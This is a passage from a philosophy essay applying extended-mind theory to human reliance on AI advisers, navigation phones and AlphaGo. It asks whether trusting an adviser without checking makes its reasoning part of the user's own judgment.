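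Gallagher, Mastrogiorgio and Petracca (2019), in *Economic Reasoning and Interaction in Socially Extended Market Institutions*, discuss something similar in business. They quote Clark's remark that where policies and competition constrain a firm tightly enough, its members are "interchangeable cogs in a larger machine." We can test whether Alexis is still judging by asking whether anything she might have noticed or thought could have changed the outcome. With the thirty-day rule, hardly anything could. This test is better than asking whether anyone else in her place would have reached the same verdict, because any competent judge would reach the same verdict in an easy case and would still be judging.

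In a fourth version, which Gallagher does not describe, the experts would give Alexis a verdict to sign. The brother is in a similar position, because he sells on his adviser's recommendation. In Gallagher's three versions, Alexis receives evidence, questions, possible answers and rules before there is a verdict, and she has to use them to reach one.

Gallagher's view seems to exclude the brother. He borrows Locke's idea that people come to own things by putting work into them, and uses it to explain what makes an institution part of one person's thinking. Alexis owns the process because she is working with the legal system. The brother has put in almost no work, so by this standard the adviser's reasoning is not his, and the sister has a much better claim to it.

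Slors (2020), in *From Notebooks to Institutions*, makes a more basic objection to the step from courts to minds, arguing that Gallagher has the relation the wrong way round. A scribble on paper can make somebody the owner of a house, but only because sellers, solicitors and everyone else treat it as a signature. The signing is part of the legal system, and Slors sees no need to add that the legal system is part of the signer's mind. Likewise, Alexis's judgment may well be a legal judgment only because of the court, but this makes her judgment part of the court's work without making the court part of her mind.

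Slors's objection seems right, and it weakens the case for AI advisers in particular. The rules of evidence make a judgment a legal one, but the woman could have decided to sell the house without an adviser, though perhaps less well. By Gallagher's own distinction, her adviser looks more like a cause of the decision than a part of it.

### Why we say that the client took advice

A client who follows his accountant's recommendation would normally say that he took her advice, not that he thought the matter through with her mind. Slors says it would be somewhat odd to count other people among the things that realise one's own mental processes. Clark and Chalmers would not be troubled by this, because they were willing to change how we use the word "belief" if doing so gave us better explanations.

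Treating an accountant as part of her client's mind makes our explanations worse. On Clark and Chalmers's view, we lose nothing by leaving the notebook out when we explain what Otto does. But if we leave the accountant out when we explain why her client claimed a deduction, we lose the reasons for claiming it, because only she had them. We also need to treat the two as separate people to make sense of their disputes, such as when he says that she misled him or she says that he ignored a warning. Little is lost, by contrast, if we say that John Wooden knew the couple's old acquaintances with some help from his wife, Nell.

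Counting the accountant's beliefs as her client's would also imply that he knows a lot of tax law, which seems wrong. Harris (2019), in *Whose (Extended) Mind Is It, Anyway?*, discusses a similar case of Aizawa's in which a student, Otis, copies his chemistry textbook onto cards and reads the answers off them in the exam. The cards may do for Otis what memory does for a student who has revised, but it seems wrong to say that Otis knows much chemistry.

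It is also unclear where a person's mind would stop, since the accountant may rely on a specialist, who relies on colleagues, and so on. Slors points out that this makes cognitive bloat far worse with people than with notebooks, because a notebook does not rely on anything else the way Otto relies on it.

### Two people, one system

A supporter of socially extended cognition can reply that two people may form a single thinking system while each keeps a mind of their own. *Why the extended mind is nothing special but is central* takes roughly this view, arguing that minds extend to other people when they pursue a task together, and that this differs from having a group mind. Gallagher and colleagues add that people can interact only if each keeps some autonomy, and warn that "pre-packaged" ways of dealing with one another can erode that autonomy.

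There is some evidence that couples work like this. As *You and your significant other* recounts, Wegner, Erber and Raymond (1991) tested the memory of 118 people who had been in close relationships for at least three months. Without instructions on how to divide the remembering, real couples remembered more than pairs of strangers. When the researchers told the pairs how to divide it, the couples did worse than the strangers, presumably because the instructions interfered with their existing habits. The result shows that couples divide up remembering in ways that outsiders can disrupt. It doesn't show that either partner's memory is part of the other's mind, since supporters of the embedded view would also expect people to do better when they know whom to ask.

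Slors gives the example of going on holiday with his wife. She buys the tickets and plans the trips while he navigates and arranges the places to stay, so each of them gets a whole holiday for about half the effort. He calls this symbiotic cognition, and it requires each person to extend the other's thinking. A teacher who extends a student's thinking does not qualify, because the student does not extend the teacher's.

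The reply answers the complaint that the accountant already has a mind, but it is less useful for showing that her judgment is also the client's. Harris argues that when a person and an object together have a mental state, the state belongs to the larger system they form, which he calls "Otto+" in the case of Otto and his notebook. On his view, the self does not expand to include the object. If we apply this to people, the judgment about the deduction belongs to the client and accountant together, and it would still be false that the client himself made it.

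This matters for a principal with an obedient AI agent. If the brother and his adviser form a system, and the system decided to sell, the agent is carrying out a decision that the brother did very little to reach. The pair may have judged well, but the brother has still stopped judging, which was the worry.

### From a human adviser to an artificial one

Clark and Chalmers say that thinkers connect with one another mainly through language. An AI adviser that converses fluently can therefore connect with its user as a spouse or an accountant does, which a notebook cannot do. It is also available at any hour, unlike an accountant. An AI adviser could match Nell Wooden on trust, reliance and accessibility, and outdo almost any professional. Anyone who accepts that an accountant can hold her client's beliefs therefore has little reason to deny that an AI adviser can hold its user's.

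But a client trusts his accountant partly because she answers for her advice, not just because she is available and articulate. If her advice is negligent, he can complain, sue her or tell his friends, and she could lose her right to practise. Slors argues more generally that we can rely on other people within institutions because they follow rules they feel bound by, and because others penalise them if they don't. A client who follows his accountant without checking her sums may have sensibly judged that someone in her position will take care. An AI adviser has no licence to lose, and although the company behind it may be liable for some of what it tells people, that is a stronger reason to trust the company's caution than to trust any particular answer.

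A human adviser also has interests, and people know how to allow for them. If an estate agent tells the woman to sell her father's house, she will remember that the agent earns a commission on the sale. An AI adviser earns no commission, so she has no such reminder that the advice is somebody else's, although the AI's maker may have an interest in what it recommends.

Without these reminders, people may well check an AI adviser less than they would check a person. By Clark's standard of low defences, the AI would then have a better claim than the accountant to be part of its user's mind, even though the user would have worse reasons for trusting it.

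## A driver and a navigation phone: automatic trust against the duty to check

Clark's standard of low defences implies that a person who checks information from a resource has less of her mind outside her head than a person who believes it at once. Record and Miller, in *Taking iPhone Seriously*, think the standard is wrong for that reason. Their example is a driver who navigates with a smartphone's GPS. A navigation phone resembles an AI adviser more than Otto's notebook does, because it calculates a new route for each journey and gives the driver directions.

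Record and Miller report that by 2011 two supporters of the extended mind had applied the idea to smartphones. Chalmers thought his iPhone met the conditions for being part of his mind, and Clark had listed iPhones, BlackBerrys, laptops and organisers among the things that could become part of a mind.

Record and Miller argue that if the extended-mind thesis is true, and the trust-and-glue conditions determine when it applies, then a navigation phone is part of the mind of an ordinary, responsible driver. But a responsible driver doesn't trust the phone automatically, so the phone fails the conditions, and they conclude that the thesis is false. A defender could reply that phones are not good enough yet. Record and Miller answer that nobody would bother to dispute a thesis that held only for imaginary equipment, such as the Babel fish, a creature in Douglas Adams's comic novels that lives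 in a person's ear and translates alien languages.

The argument is a stronger objection to the conditions than to the thesis. Chalmers evidently regards none of the four conditions as necessary, so a defender could give up automatic endorsement and keep the thesis. Record and Miller say early in the chapter that we should reject the thesis, but at the end they call for rejecting the trust condition and re-evaluating the thesis. Their arguments support the second, more modest conclusion. That conclusion is still a serious problem for anyone who claims that an adviser belongs to its user's mind because she trusts it as she trusts her memory.

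### What skilled drivers do

Barry Brown and Eric Laurier put cameras in people's cars to study ordinary driving with GPS, according to VOA Learning English. Their 2012 paper, *The Normal, Natural Troubles of Driving with GPS*, is the source of most of Record and Miller's evidence. Some of the troubles come from the driver, who may have typed in the wrong destination. Others come from the map, which may have the wrong name for a road, lack the latest roadworks or place a destination hundreds of metres from where it is. At motorway speed, an instruction can come too late for the driver to follow safely, or she can be in a lane that makes the next turn impossible. "Continue" may or may not require her to do something. Because the devices keep strictly to the law, they may send her round the block to a car park she can already see across a solid white line.

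Brown told VOA that perhaps the most important lesson was that "you have to know what you're doing when you use a GPS." Record and Miller call the habits that help drivers cope "practices of trust". A driver tries out a new app on a route she already knows, to see whether it chooses the way she would have gone. She looks over the whole route before setting off. On the road she compares the instructions with the signs, and when she leaves the route to buy petrol, she ignores the phone until she returns to the route.

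Some of this is compatible with automatic endorsement. Record and Miller distinguish monitoring from checking. A driver who monitors her phone stays alert for problems, for instance by glancing at the screen now and then to see that it is still on, but she doesn't doubt its directions. A driver who checks compares the directions with something else, such as a road sign, to see whether they are right. Otto could monitor his notebook this way and still believe every entry as he reads it, but if he checked the entries, he would no longer be endorsing them automatically.

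Clark accepts this consequence. He had conceded to Sterelny that a notebook Otto double-checks would "cease to unproblematically count" as part of Otto's cognitive equipment. He thought the concession did little to weaken his view, because people seldom have reason to doubt what they rely on in this way.

Record and Miller first argue that such reasons are common. Skilled drivers check their phones' directions on ordinary journeys, and they ought to. If checking removes the phone from a driver's mind, then the phone is part of a credulous driver's mind but not a responsible driver's. Record and Miller think a theory with this result is mistaken.

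Their list of practices is too long, though. A driver who ignores the phone while she looks for petrol still trusts its route to her destination. She just wants to go somewhere else first, much as Inga could remember the way to the museum and stop for coffee before going there. A driver who has to touch the screen to find out which exit lane to take is asking for more information, and she may believe whatever she gets. Trying out a new app on a familiar road is a check, but Record and Miller themselves say that the phone becomes a candidate for being part of her mind only after she has finished this kind of practice. That leaves mainly looking over the route and comparing instructions with signs. Drivers do these things often, so the argument still holds, but these practices show less distrust in everyday driving than the full list suggests.

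It also works better against Clark than against Chalmers. Clark's version of automatic endorsement rules out critical scrutiny, while Chalmers evidently means little more by it than consciously believing what one reads or hears. A driver could hear "turn left at the lights", believe that her road is on the left, and still look at the sign. She would have both endorsed the instruction and checked it. On Chalmers's reading, the phone fails the endorsement condition only if she withholds belief until she sees the sign, and on a familiar sort of road she probably doesn't.

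### Two drivers who should have looked

Record and Miller support the duty to check with news reports of drivers who followed their devices onto railway tracks, into the sea or into dangerous neighbourhoods. In one case from the West Bank, two Israeli soldiers using the navigation app Waze drove into the Qalandia refugee camp by mistake, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Blunder turns deadly when two Israeli soldiers using Waze* (2016). Residents attacked the jeep, and a gun battle broke out when the army came to rescue the soldiers. A Palestinian man died, and the United Nations later recorded that a second man had died of his wounds. Israel's defence minister said that the app had led the soldiers into the camp, and that people should know their surroundings and not follow technology blindly.

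Waze, however, told the newspaper that somebody had switched off the setting that avoids areas prohibited to Israelis, and that the driver had left the suggested route and passed red warning signs. Record and Miller mention this reply in a note and treat it as an attempt to shift the blame. But if it is true, the soldiers did not get into trouble by trusting the app, because they were no longer following it. On either account they should have looked at the signs, so the case is a better example of the duty to check than of the danger of automatic trust.

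Robert Jones, a driver from Doncaster, is a clearer example of automatic trust. In March 2009 he followed his satnav up a steep, narrow path in West Yorkshire until his BMW hung over the edge of a 100-foot cliff. He told the Huddersfield Examiner that the satnav kept identifying the path as a road even as it grew narrower and steeper, "so I just trusted it." Magistrates found him guilty of driving without due care and attention, fined him £370 and put six penalty points on his licence (Murphy 2009, *Driver fined after satnav nearly takes him over cliff*). The court evidently did not think the satnav's instructions excused him from looking where he was going.

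Record and Miller suggest that people who have such accidents are not skilled users. But Jones drove for a living and said that he relied on his satnav for his job, so he must have had a great deal of practice with it. One could answer that he lacked the skill of knowing when to distrust it, but then "skilled users check" is true by definition and the accidents are no evidence for it. The more worrying possibility is that long practice made him less careful. A user whose device has been right on hundreds of journeys has little reason to keep checking it, and this is also when the device best meets the trust-and-glue conditions.

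### Memories that people doubt

People doubt their memories too. Inga might be only fairly sure that the museum is on 53rd Street and check the street sign. Nobody would say that her memory had left her mind while she looked. If Otto checks the sign because his handwriting is smudged, the parity principle seems to imply that his notebook likewise remains part of his mind, since it is not supposed to matter whether the information is stored inside or outside the head.

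Record and Miller point out that Clark could have answered their objection by saying this, because drivers could then check their phones as much as they liked. Instead, he said that a notebook stops counting as part of the mind once its owner doubts it, while a doubted memory still counts. They conclude that he values the trust condition above the parity principle.

He may have had no choice. A memory is connected to the rest of Inga's brain whether she trusts it or not. The notebook has no such connection to Otto, and only the way he uses it makes it his in the sense the thesis needs. If he begins to treat it like a stranger's directions, it is hard to say why it should be part of his mind when the stranger is not. But requiring trust only for the notebook sets a stricter standard for things outside the head than for things inside it, which the parity principle was meant to forbid.

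### When more depends on the answer

Record and Miller's second argument is that the duty to check grows with the stakes. They hold that the evidence a person needs for a belief depends partly on what she stands to lose if it is false. Someone watching a medical drama may believe on slight evidence that an operation is safe, but a surgeon about to perform it needs much better evidence. They insist this is a standard for responsible belief and not only a moral rule about taking care of patients.

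Driving is usually high-stakes by this measure, even on the way to see friends. It is probably the most dangerous thing most people do regularly, and a driver who is unsure of the way may swerve into a turning at the last moment or make an illegal U-turn. If checking a phone stops it from being part of a driver's mind, the same phone will be part of her mind on an empty country road but not at a busy junction.

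Something similar would happen to Otto if he had an operation tomorrow morning and his notebook contained the hospital's address. Because a mistake would be serious, he would call the hospital to confirm it. By Clark's concession, the entry would then no longer clearly count as one of his beliefs. Inga might call for the same reason, but she would still believe the address she remembered, if a little nervously. So whenever an entry mattered a great deal to Otto, it would be doubtful whether it was part of his mind.

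This hardly matters for extended cognition, because nobody expects a process to continue when it is not in use. The Tetris player's screen is part of her thinking, if it ever is, only while she plays. It is a bigger problem for extended belief, because a standing belief is supposed to last from one use to the next. It is strange to say that Otto had a belief about the hospital's address until he realised how much depended on it. Clark and Chalmers allowed that some intermediate cases have no definite answer, but they had in mind people who used their organisers irregularly, and Otto uses his notebook as regularly as ever.

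Record and Miller's argument doesn't really depend on the view that standards of evidence rise with the stakes, which many philosophers reject. As they say in a note, people do check their devices out of caution, whether or not they have a duty to, and the checking alone means that the condition of automatic trust isn't met.

### Endorsing the phone and endorsing what it says

Their third argument concerns past endorsement, the condition that Otto had already accepted the address when he wrote it down. Record and Miller give Otto a twin, Edgar, who has the same memory problems but carries a smartphone. When Edgar wants to go to the museum, he looks up the route in a map application and sets off. He seems as well placed to find the museum as Otto or Inga. It would be odd to say that he remembered where it was, but we might say that he and the phone together have a good sense of direction.

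However, Edgar has never seen this route before. He may have endorsed the device by deciding earlier that the application was a good one, but he has not endorsed its contents, whereas Otto accepted each entry in his notebook separately. Notes that Edgar typed himself would be no different from Otto's, but the phone's maps, search results and recommendations come from databases that large institutions maintain or that algorithms compile from other users' data.

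Endorsing a device is much weaker than endorsing an entry. When Otto wrote down the address, he could see it and could have rejected it. Edgar, deciding in January that his map application is reliable, is predicting how good thousands of answers he hasn't seen will be. If the application sends him over a closed bridge in June, it would be misleading to say he had already accepted that route.

Record and Miller object that the obvious remedy, dropping the past-endorsement condition as Clark later did, would let in too many beliefs. They use Rupert's example of a telephone operator, through whom Otto would then have beliefs about every listed number. A map application makes the problem worse. Edgar would believe, before asking, that each of several million addresses is where the database places it. He would also have beliefs about the quickest route between any two of them, although no one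 has ever worked out most of those routes. The other three conditions can't exclude any of these beliefs, because they concern Edgar's relation to the phone, which is the same for every address.

Record and Miller consider an alternative description, in which directory assistance gives Otto a new faculty for perceiving telephone numbers instead of extending his memory. This avoids crediting him with millions of beliefs, since people don't already believe everything they would see if they turned their heads. It also suits a navigation phone rather well. But a sense supplies new information, and a person can doubt her senses or look again, so the comparison doesn't support the claim that Edgar already believed what the phone told him.

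Harry Halpin, a philosopher of the Web, proposed keeping the condition but letting someone else do the endorsing, perhaps a whole community of users. Record and Miller object that nobody may have endorsed a result that an algorithm produces. They mention personalised maps, which choose the businesses to show each person based on that person's searches, through a process users can't see. Even where a community has checked the contents, a person may still have to vouch for them herself if a lot depends on them. The remaining option is to keep past endorsement in its original, strict form. That would exclude most of what people use smartphones for, although supporters of the thesis had presented smartphones as a triumph for it.

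Record and Miller accept that a phone's failure to meet the past-endorsement condition does not by itself seriously threaten the thesis. The failure matters because it changes when information has to be checked. Otto could trust his notebook without rechecking it because he had checked each entry when he wrote it. If no one has checked a piece of information before it reaches Edgar, he needs to check it when it arrives, but the trust condition requires him to accept it automatically.

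An AI adviser puts its user in Edgar's position. A year of sensible answers may give her a good reason to endorse the adviser, but she has not yet examined its next answer.

### Knowledge without checking

Some philosophers think that a person can't gain knowledge from sources she takes no care over. Pritchard (2010), in *Cognitive ability and the extended cognition thesis*, uses the example of Temp, who forms beliefs about the temperature of his room by reading a thermometer. The thermometer is broken, but a hidden helper keeps adjusting the heating so that the room matches whatever the thermometer shows. Temp's beliefs are always true, but Pritchard says he doesn't know the temperature because his success owes nothing to his own abilities. On Pritchard's view, a person has knowledge only if her success is to a significant degree to her own credit.

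Pritchard thought that Otto could satisfy this requirement because he realised his memory was failing and deliberately took up the notebook, which was a sensible and conscientious thing to do. Clark replies in *What "Extended Me" Knows* (2015) that he and Chalmers left this part out of the story on purpose. People don't normally treat their own memory as equipment whose reliability they have to manage, and the more Otto treats the notebook that way, the less it resembles memory.

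Clark describes the resulting difficulty as a dilemma. If Otto consciously treats the notebook as something to check, it can give him knowledge, but at that moment it looks like external equipment. If he doesn't, it can be part of his mind, but by Pritchard's requirement it seems unable to give him knowledge. Clark regards this as a threat to the idea of the extended mind itself, because it would be odd if a person's beliefs could extend into a notebook but her knowledge never could.

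He answers that the brain can do the checking without the person being aware of it. He relies on predictive processing, a theory that the brain constantly predicts sensory input and corrects itself when it is wrong. It gives more weight to sources it expects to be reliable in the circumstances, so sight counts for less in fog. It learns these weights from past errors.

Clark illustrates the idea with Temp2, whose thermometer misleads her on Wednesdays, when her hidden helper takes the day off. Over time her brain comes to associate the word "Wednesday" on her computer screen with bad readings, and she ignores the thermometer on those days without realizing it. If the helper switched to Tuesdays, her brain would slowly adjust. Clark thinks Temp2 shows a real form of care about her sources, and that Otto's brain could weigh his notebook the same way it weighs his biological memory. Otto would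 then be sensitive to the notebook's reliability without having to inspect it.

Record and Miller answer that unconscious sensitivity is not enough for responsibility. They compare two people doing a difficult calculation, one who gets the right answer instantly by an unconscious process and can't say how, and another who works it out slowly on paper and can explain and justify every step. We often require people to be able to do what the second person does. If a phone suggests a strange route, a responsible driver may need to ask herself what is wrong with it, not just feel uneasy. Record and Miller support the contrast with the psychological theory that people have a fast, automatic system of reasoning and a slow, conscious one. They admit that psychologists dispute this theory, but say their answer requires only that the processes Clark describes can't produce reasons.

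Clark could accept all this and say that he was explaining knowledge, which doesn't always require reasons. But his reply has a more practical limitation. The brain can learn to discount a bad source only if it finds out, ideally many times, that the source was wrong. Temp2 gets feedback every week, and a driver usually notices a wrong turning within minutes. The woman, however, will sell her father's house only once. If the adviser undervalues it, she may never find out, and even if she does, she has no other house to sell. When decisions are rare or their results are hard to judge, the brain gets little feedback from which to learn, unconsciously, how much to trust a source.

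Clark still sees a place for conscious checking. He says it lets us ask whether a calculator is faulty when its answer looks far too large, and we often need it when we first use a new tool. But he holds that conscious checking, while it lasts, works against the tool becoming part of the mind. He ends by asking how designers and users might be properly cautious about new technology while also absorbing it deeply into their thinking, which he calls a "delicate balancing act".

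Pritchard later came close to Clark's position. In *Extended virtue epistemology* (2018), he agrees that if a person needs independent reasons for trusting her iPhone, it becomes an instrument again. He now thinks that knowledge requires only that the phone fit in with the rest of her thinking. For example, she must adjust when its answers conflict with what she remembers, which she can do without reflecting. But he makes an exception for intellectual virtues such as conscientiousness, the trait that leads a scientist to double-check her data. People can't acquire these virtues passively, he argues, because having one involves consciously caring about the truth and endorsing the habit for that reason. Even if a device helps somebody become conscientious, her conscientiousness does not extend into the device.

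If Pritchard is right, a phone or an adviser can at most become part of a person's abilities. Deciding whether to rely on those abilities in a particular case would still be up to her. The sister also differs from the brother in this respect, because he never considers whether to accept the answer.

### Putting the checks inside the system

The extended-mind argument might cover careful drivers in another way. Perhaps a skilled driver automatically trusts the combination of the phone and her habit of looking at the signs. After a few months she no longer thinks of looking as a separate step. The extended system would then include the phone, the signs and the habit, so careful use would no longer count against it.

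Record and Miller consider this proposal and give an example of checks that must not become automatic. During take-off and landing, one pilot of a large aircraft reads out a checklist while the other makes each check and confirms it aloud. This is meant to keep both pilots consciously aware of what could be wrong. Record and Miller add that the proposal would dramatically change what "automatic trust" means, but they don't object if Clark and Chalmers want to make that change.

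It does give the right answer about the careful driver, and it fits Gallagher's complaint that checking a notebook is also thinking and shouldn't disqualify the notebook. But the trust condition now excludes very little, because almost everyone automatically believes something once they have checked it to their own satisfaction. If a reader always has two newspapers with her, regularly compares them and believes what they agree on, both newspapers would be part of her mind. The condition was supposed to distinguish Otto's notebook from sources he treats as other people's opinions, but the larger system can include any number of those sources.

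A second version of the proposal replaces trust with responsibility. In *You Do the Maths* (2012), Tom Roberts argued that information in an outside device can be among a person's beliefs only if she can take responsibility for it, which requires understanding how the device produced it. He accepts that a mathematician who uses a calculating device skilfully meets this condition. Many uses of smartphones don't, and neither would most uses of an AI adviser whose workings are hidden from its user. Record and Miller sympathise with Roberts, but they think he can show at most that a process such as calculating extends beyond the body. To extend beliefs as well, he would have to give up the trust condition, because being responsible for outside information often means being sceptical about it.

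So defenders can save the thesis by redefining the system, but they lose their argument that steady, unquestioning reliance turns an adviser's reasoning into the user's own. On the revised view, the reliance is acceptable because someone questions the adviser when necessary, and here that person is the driver. If she stopped looking at the signs, the system would lose its checks, even though the phone would work exactly as before.

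### One adviser, a sofa and a house

Suppose the woman is clearing her father's house and asks her AI adviser what to do with a worn sofa. It recommends a charity that collects furniture, and she calls the charity without thinking about it. Two days later a buyer offers less for the house than she had hoped, and the adviser recommends accepting. This time she asks which recent sales it used for comparison. She looks them up, finds that two of the houses are on a main road while her father's isn't, and turns the offer down.

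The adviser was equally available on both days, and she had the same general opinion of it. By Clark's concession, it was a good candidate for being part of her mind when she asked about the sofa and a poor one when she asked about the house. Yet the judgment about the house is much more clearly hers, because she made it with help and her own contribution changed the result. About the sofa, she only passed on what the adviser had told her. It was reasonable to let the adviser replace her judgment there, because the worst likely outcome was a wasted telephone call and she had more important things to think about.

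Her brother would have followed both recommendations. The adviser meets the trust condition for him both times. An obedient AI agent handling the sale for him would have accepted the low offer on his instructions, and he would have got the same price whether or not the adviser counted as part of his mind.

The sister's method depends on her telling small questions from large ones, and she could get this wrong, since the old sofa might be valuable. Monitoring may be enough to guard against such mistakes. Checking every answer would take so long that she might as well not have an adviser. If she is paying some attention when the charity's van arrives, she may recognise the maker's label, stop the men from loading the sofa and ring a dealer.

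## The man who placed AlphaGo's stones: when the adviser does all the reasoning

The woman clearing her father's house could have saved the sofa because she was free to act on what she noticed. The man who placed AlphaGo's stones in a March 2016 match had no such freedom. AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, was playing Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory. AlphaGo could not place stones itself, so a DeepMind employee sat opposite Lee and placed them wherever the program recommended. AlphaGo won four games to one, according to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*.

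Nyholm (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement*, asks whether this employee, who physically made the moves that beat Lee four times, had gained the ability to play Go better than Lee. If AlphaGo was part of his mind during the match, it seems he had. But hardly anyone would say so, and Google announced the result as AlphaGo's victory.

Nyholm supposes that the man had at best a vague idea of how to play. He was in fact Aja Huang, a strong amateur player whom Scientific American's *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* (2016) identifies as DeepMind's lead programmer. Huang deserves some credit for AlphaGo, as a coach does for a champion, but he wasn't the one playing. However well he understood the games, his understanding had no effect on the moves, because his job was to place the stones for the moves AlphaGo selected. His skill therefore makes no difference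 to the question about his mind.

### Whether he meets the conditions

Besides the trust-and-glue conditions, Nyholm sets out three conditions from Clark and Chalmers for a person and an outside thing to form a "coupled cognitive system". Both must play an active part and affect each other. Both must help govern behaviour in the way a mind usually does. And the system must become less capable without the outside thing.

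Huang and AlphaGo meet these conditions rather well. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* reports that he transferred moves to and from the real board, so AlphaGo depended on him to learn what Lee had played. AlphaGo chose where Huang placed the stones. Without it, Huang would surely have lost easily to Lee.

Huang does less well on the trust-and-glue conditions. He had easy access to AlphaGo's moves, but only for five games in one week, which is too brief to make AlphaGo a constant in his life. It is also doubtful whether he endorsed the moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo put the chance of a human choosing its 37th move in the second game at 1 in 10,000. Huang would have had to place that stone even if he had thought the move a blunder, so he had to obey AlphaGo but did not have to believe it. The brother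 who sells the house because his adviser says so does believe that he should sell, so he meets the endorsement condition, which Huang may have failed.

Nyholm also reports that even people sympathetic to the extended-mind argument accept a limit to it. The philosopher Karina Vold argues that some AI systems extend their users' minds, but that this becomes less plausible the more independently a system works. A phone app that needs continual input from its user is a better candidate than a fully self-driving car. In a 2023 talk, Chalmers suggested that ChatGPT might work too independently to extend its user's mind. By this standard, AlphaGo was not part of Huang's mind.

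AlphaGo's independence alone cannot justify that intuitive answer, because much of the brain also works without supervision. Inga, for example, doesn't direct the process that finds the museum's address in her memory. The more important difference is what each person can do with the result. Inga can combine the address with other things she knows, such as that the museum is closed today, and change her plans, whereas Huang could only play the move AlphaGo recommended.

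### Acting as if one could play

Nyholm asks whether AI can enhance people. The philosophers Neil Levy and John Danaher distinguish internal enhancements, such as a drug that improves concentration, from external ones, such as an app that gives good advice. This distinction weakens if minds can extend into their surroundings, because an external aid that becomes part of someone's mind enhances the mind itself. On that view, if AlphaGo extended Huang's mind, it made him a better Go player than Lee for a week.

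To test this idea, Nyholm imagines that AlphaGo whispers its moves through a hidden earbud and that nobody else knows. Lee would think he was facing a stronger player. But the man with the earbud resembles the man in the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, who receives messages in Chinese and looks up in a rule book which characters to send back. His replies convince people outside that they are writing to a Chinese speaker. Searle wanted to show that a computer could likewise give the right answers without understanding them. That conclusion is controversial, but Nyholm mainly needs the premise that the man doesn't understand Chinese, which few people dispute. The man still wouldn't understand Chinese if he used a program like ChatGPT instead of the book.

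A well-known reply to Searle is that the man and the book together understand Chinese. Similarly, Huang and AlphaGo together could beat Lee. But this attributes the ability to the pair, and a robot arm could have done Huang's part.

Nyholm distinguishes four possibilities. An AI system may enhance a person's mind by extending it, or it may only enable the person to behave as if he were more intelligent. It may also do either for an organised group. He thinks the as-if kind, which he calls a "quasi-enhancement", is easier to achieve for individuals. With groups the two are harder to tell apart. The philosopher Christian List argues that a group's intelligence is always somewhat artificial, because it doesn't come from the natural intelligence of any one member. It is natural to say that DeepMind beat Lee, since its staff built the program, entered it in the match and placed its stones, but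 it doesn't follow that Huang beat him.

### Whether praise is a fair test

To decide whether AI has really enhanced a person, Nyholm prefers to ask whether she deserves praise for what she does. He also considers asking whether she now acts in ways that are good or have good effects, but finds this too behaviouristic, since the man with the earbud would pass. According to Hannah Maslen and colleagues, praise usually requires some special effort, talent, sacrifice or other excellence. The man placing AlphaGo's stones shows none of these by following its instructions, so he has at most a quasi-enhancement.

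The test gives a plausible answer about him, but it is a poor guide to whose judgment something was. Inga deserves no praise for knowing where the museum is, but her belief is still her own, and most everyday judgments are like this. Blame is no better a guide, because if the brother sells too cheaply on his adviser's word, we may blame him for not judging for himself.

The test is also circular when we use it to find out where a mind ends. If AlphaGo had been part of Huang's mind, its talent for Go would arguably have been his, and he might have deserved praise after all. Nyholm recognises that the two questions are connected, since he says that an AI system truly enhances a person only if it is part of their extended mind and they can take credit for what they do with that mind. So we have to know whether AlphaGo was part of Huang's mind before we can decide how much credit he deserves.

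### The same moves found inside his head

The parity principle seems to offer a more direct answer. Suppose a man finds moves as good as AlphaGo's through a process in his own brain that he can't explain. We would readily say that he found them, since experts often can't explain how they reach a conclusion. By parity, AlphaGo's search for moves should count as part of the stone-placer's thinking, although intuitively it wasn't.

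The conflict depends on how we imagine the process inside his head. It might be connected to everything else he thinks about the game, so that he sees which groups of stones are in danger, plays more gently against a child, and abandons a plan when he notices something better. Or it might be AlphaGo running on a chip in his skull, with an inner voice that tells him where to play while he has no idea why. Only the chip resembles what happened in the match. Most of us would hesitate to say that a man who obeyed it was finding the moves, and the parity principle applies only where we would not hesitate. Searle similarly argued that the man in the Chinese room could memorise the whole rule book and do everything in his head without understanding Chinese.

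A critic can therefore accept the parity principle and still deny that the man who placed the stones was playing. On that principle, where a process happens doesn't affect whether it is part of his thinking. So if a process wouldn't count as his thinking if it happened inside his head, it doesn't count when it happens outside.

The parity principle also leaves open whose thinking a process is. Smart's *Human-Extended Machine Cognition* proposes a version for machines: if we would call a process cognitive when it happens in a human head, we should also call it cognitive when a machine carries it out. AlphaGo's search for moves would presumably qualify, and it would still qualify if AlphaGo had a robot arm and no human helper. So even if the parity principle shows that some thinking happened outside Huang's head, all of that thinking may have been AlphaGo's.

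### Who is at the centre

Clark answers the question of ownership by placing a human being at the centre of extended cognition. Smart (2017), in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, quotes his view that cognition is "organism centered even when it is not organism bound." Thinking can spread into notebooks and phones, on this view, but the living person, and especially her brain, remains the core and "currently the most active element". Clark compares her to a spider that spins and maintains its web, because she makes, chooses or looks after the outside resources she thinks with. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he still says that human beings build hybrid thinking systems by nature.

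Smart's objection is that extension can also go the other way. The devices people use to reach online systems can also let those systems reach people and use their abilities. He calls the result human-extended machine cognition, meaning that people serve as parts of a machine's thinking.

Smart argues for this with a substitution. If a computer handed one step of a calculation to a backup processor, we would count the processor as part of the machinery. Smart sees no reason to exclude a person who does that step in the same time and with the same results. His real example is Galaxy Zoo, a website whose volunteers sorted pictures of galaxies by shape. If software took over their part of the work, the whole process would clearly take place in the machine. He concludes that when the volunteers did the sorting, they and the machine together carried out the same cognitive process.

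Smart sets three criteria for a case of this kind. The process must be cognitive, people and technology must carry it out together, and the technology must do most of the controlling and coordinating. Without the third criterion, we couldn't tell whether people were extending the machine's abilities or the machine was extending theirs.

Neither Clark's description nor Smart's fits Huang exactly. He was not the most active element in the search for moves, and in placing the stones he did nothing to create or improve AlphaGo. But he also contributed little to AlphaGo's reasoning. The Galaxy Zoo volunteers had to decide what they saw in pictures, while Huang did what a camera and a robot arm would have done, and we wouldn't normally count those as part of a program's reasoning. AlphaGo didn't recruit him either, since people at DeepMind made the arrangements.

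The brother is a harder case. He chose his adviser and can stop using it, so in one respect he is the spider. But if he approves whatever it recommends, the adviser is much more active in the judging than he is. Clark's description combines two roles, choosing the resources and doing most of the thinking, and the brother has only the first. Clark's word "currently" at least allows for this.

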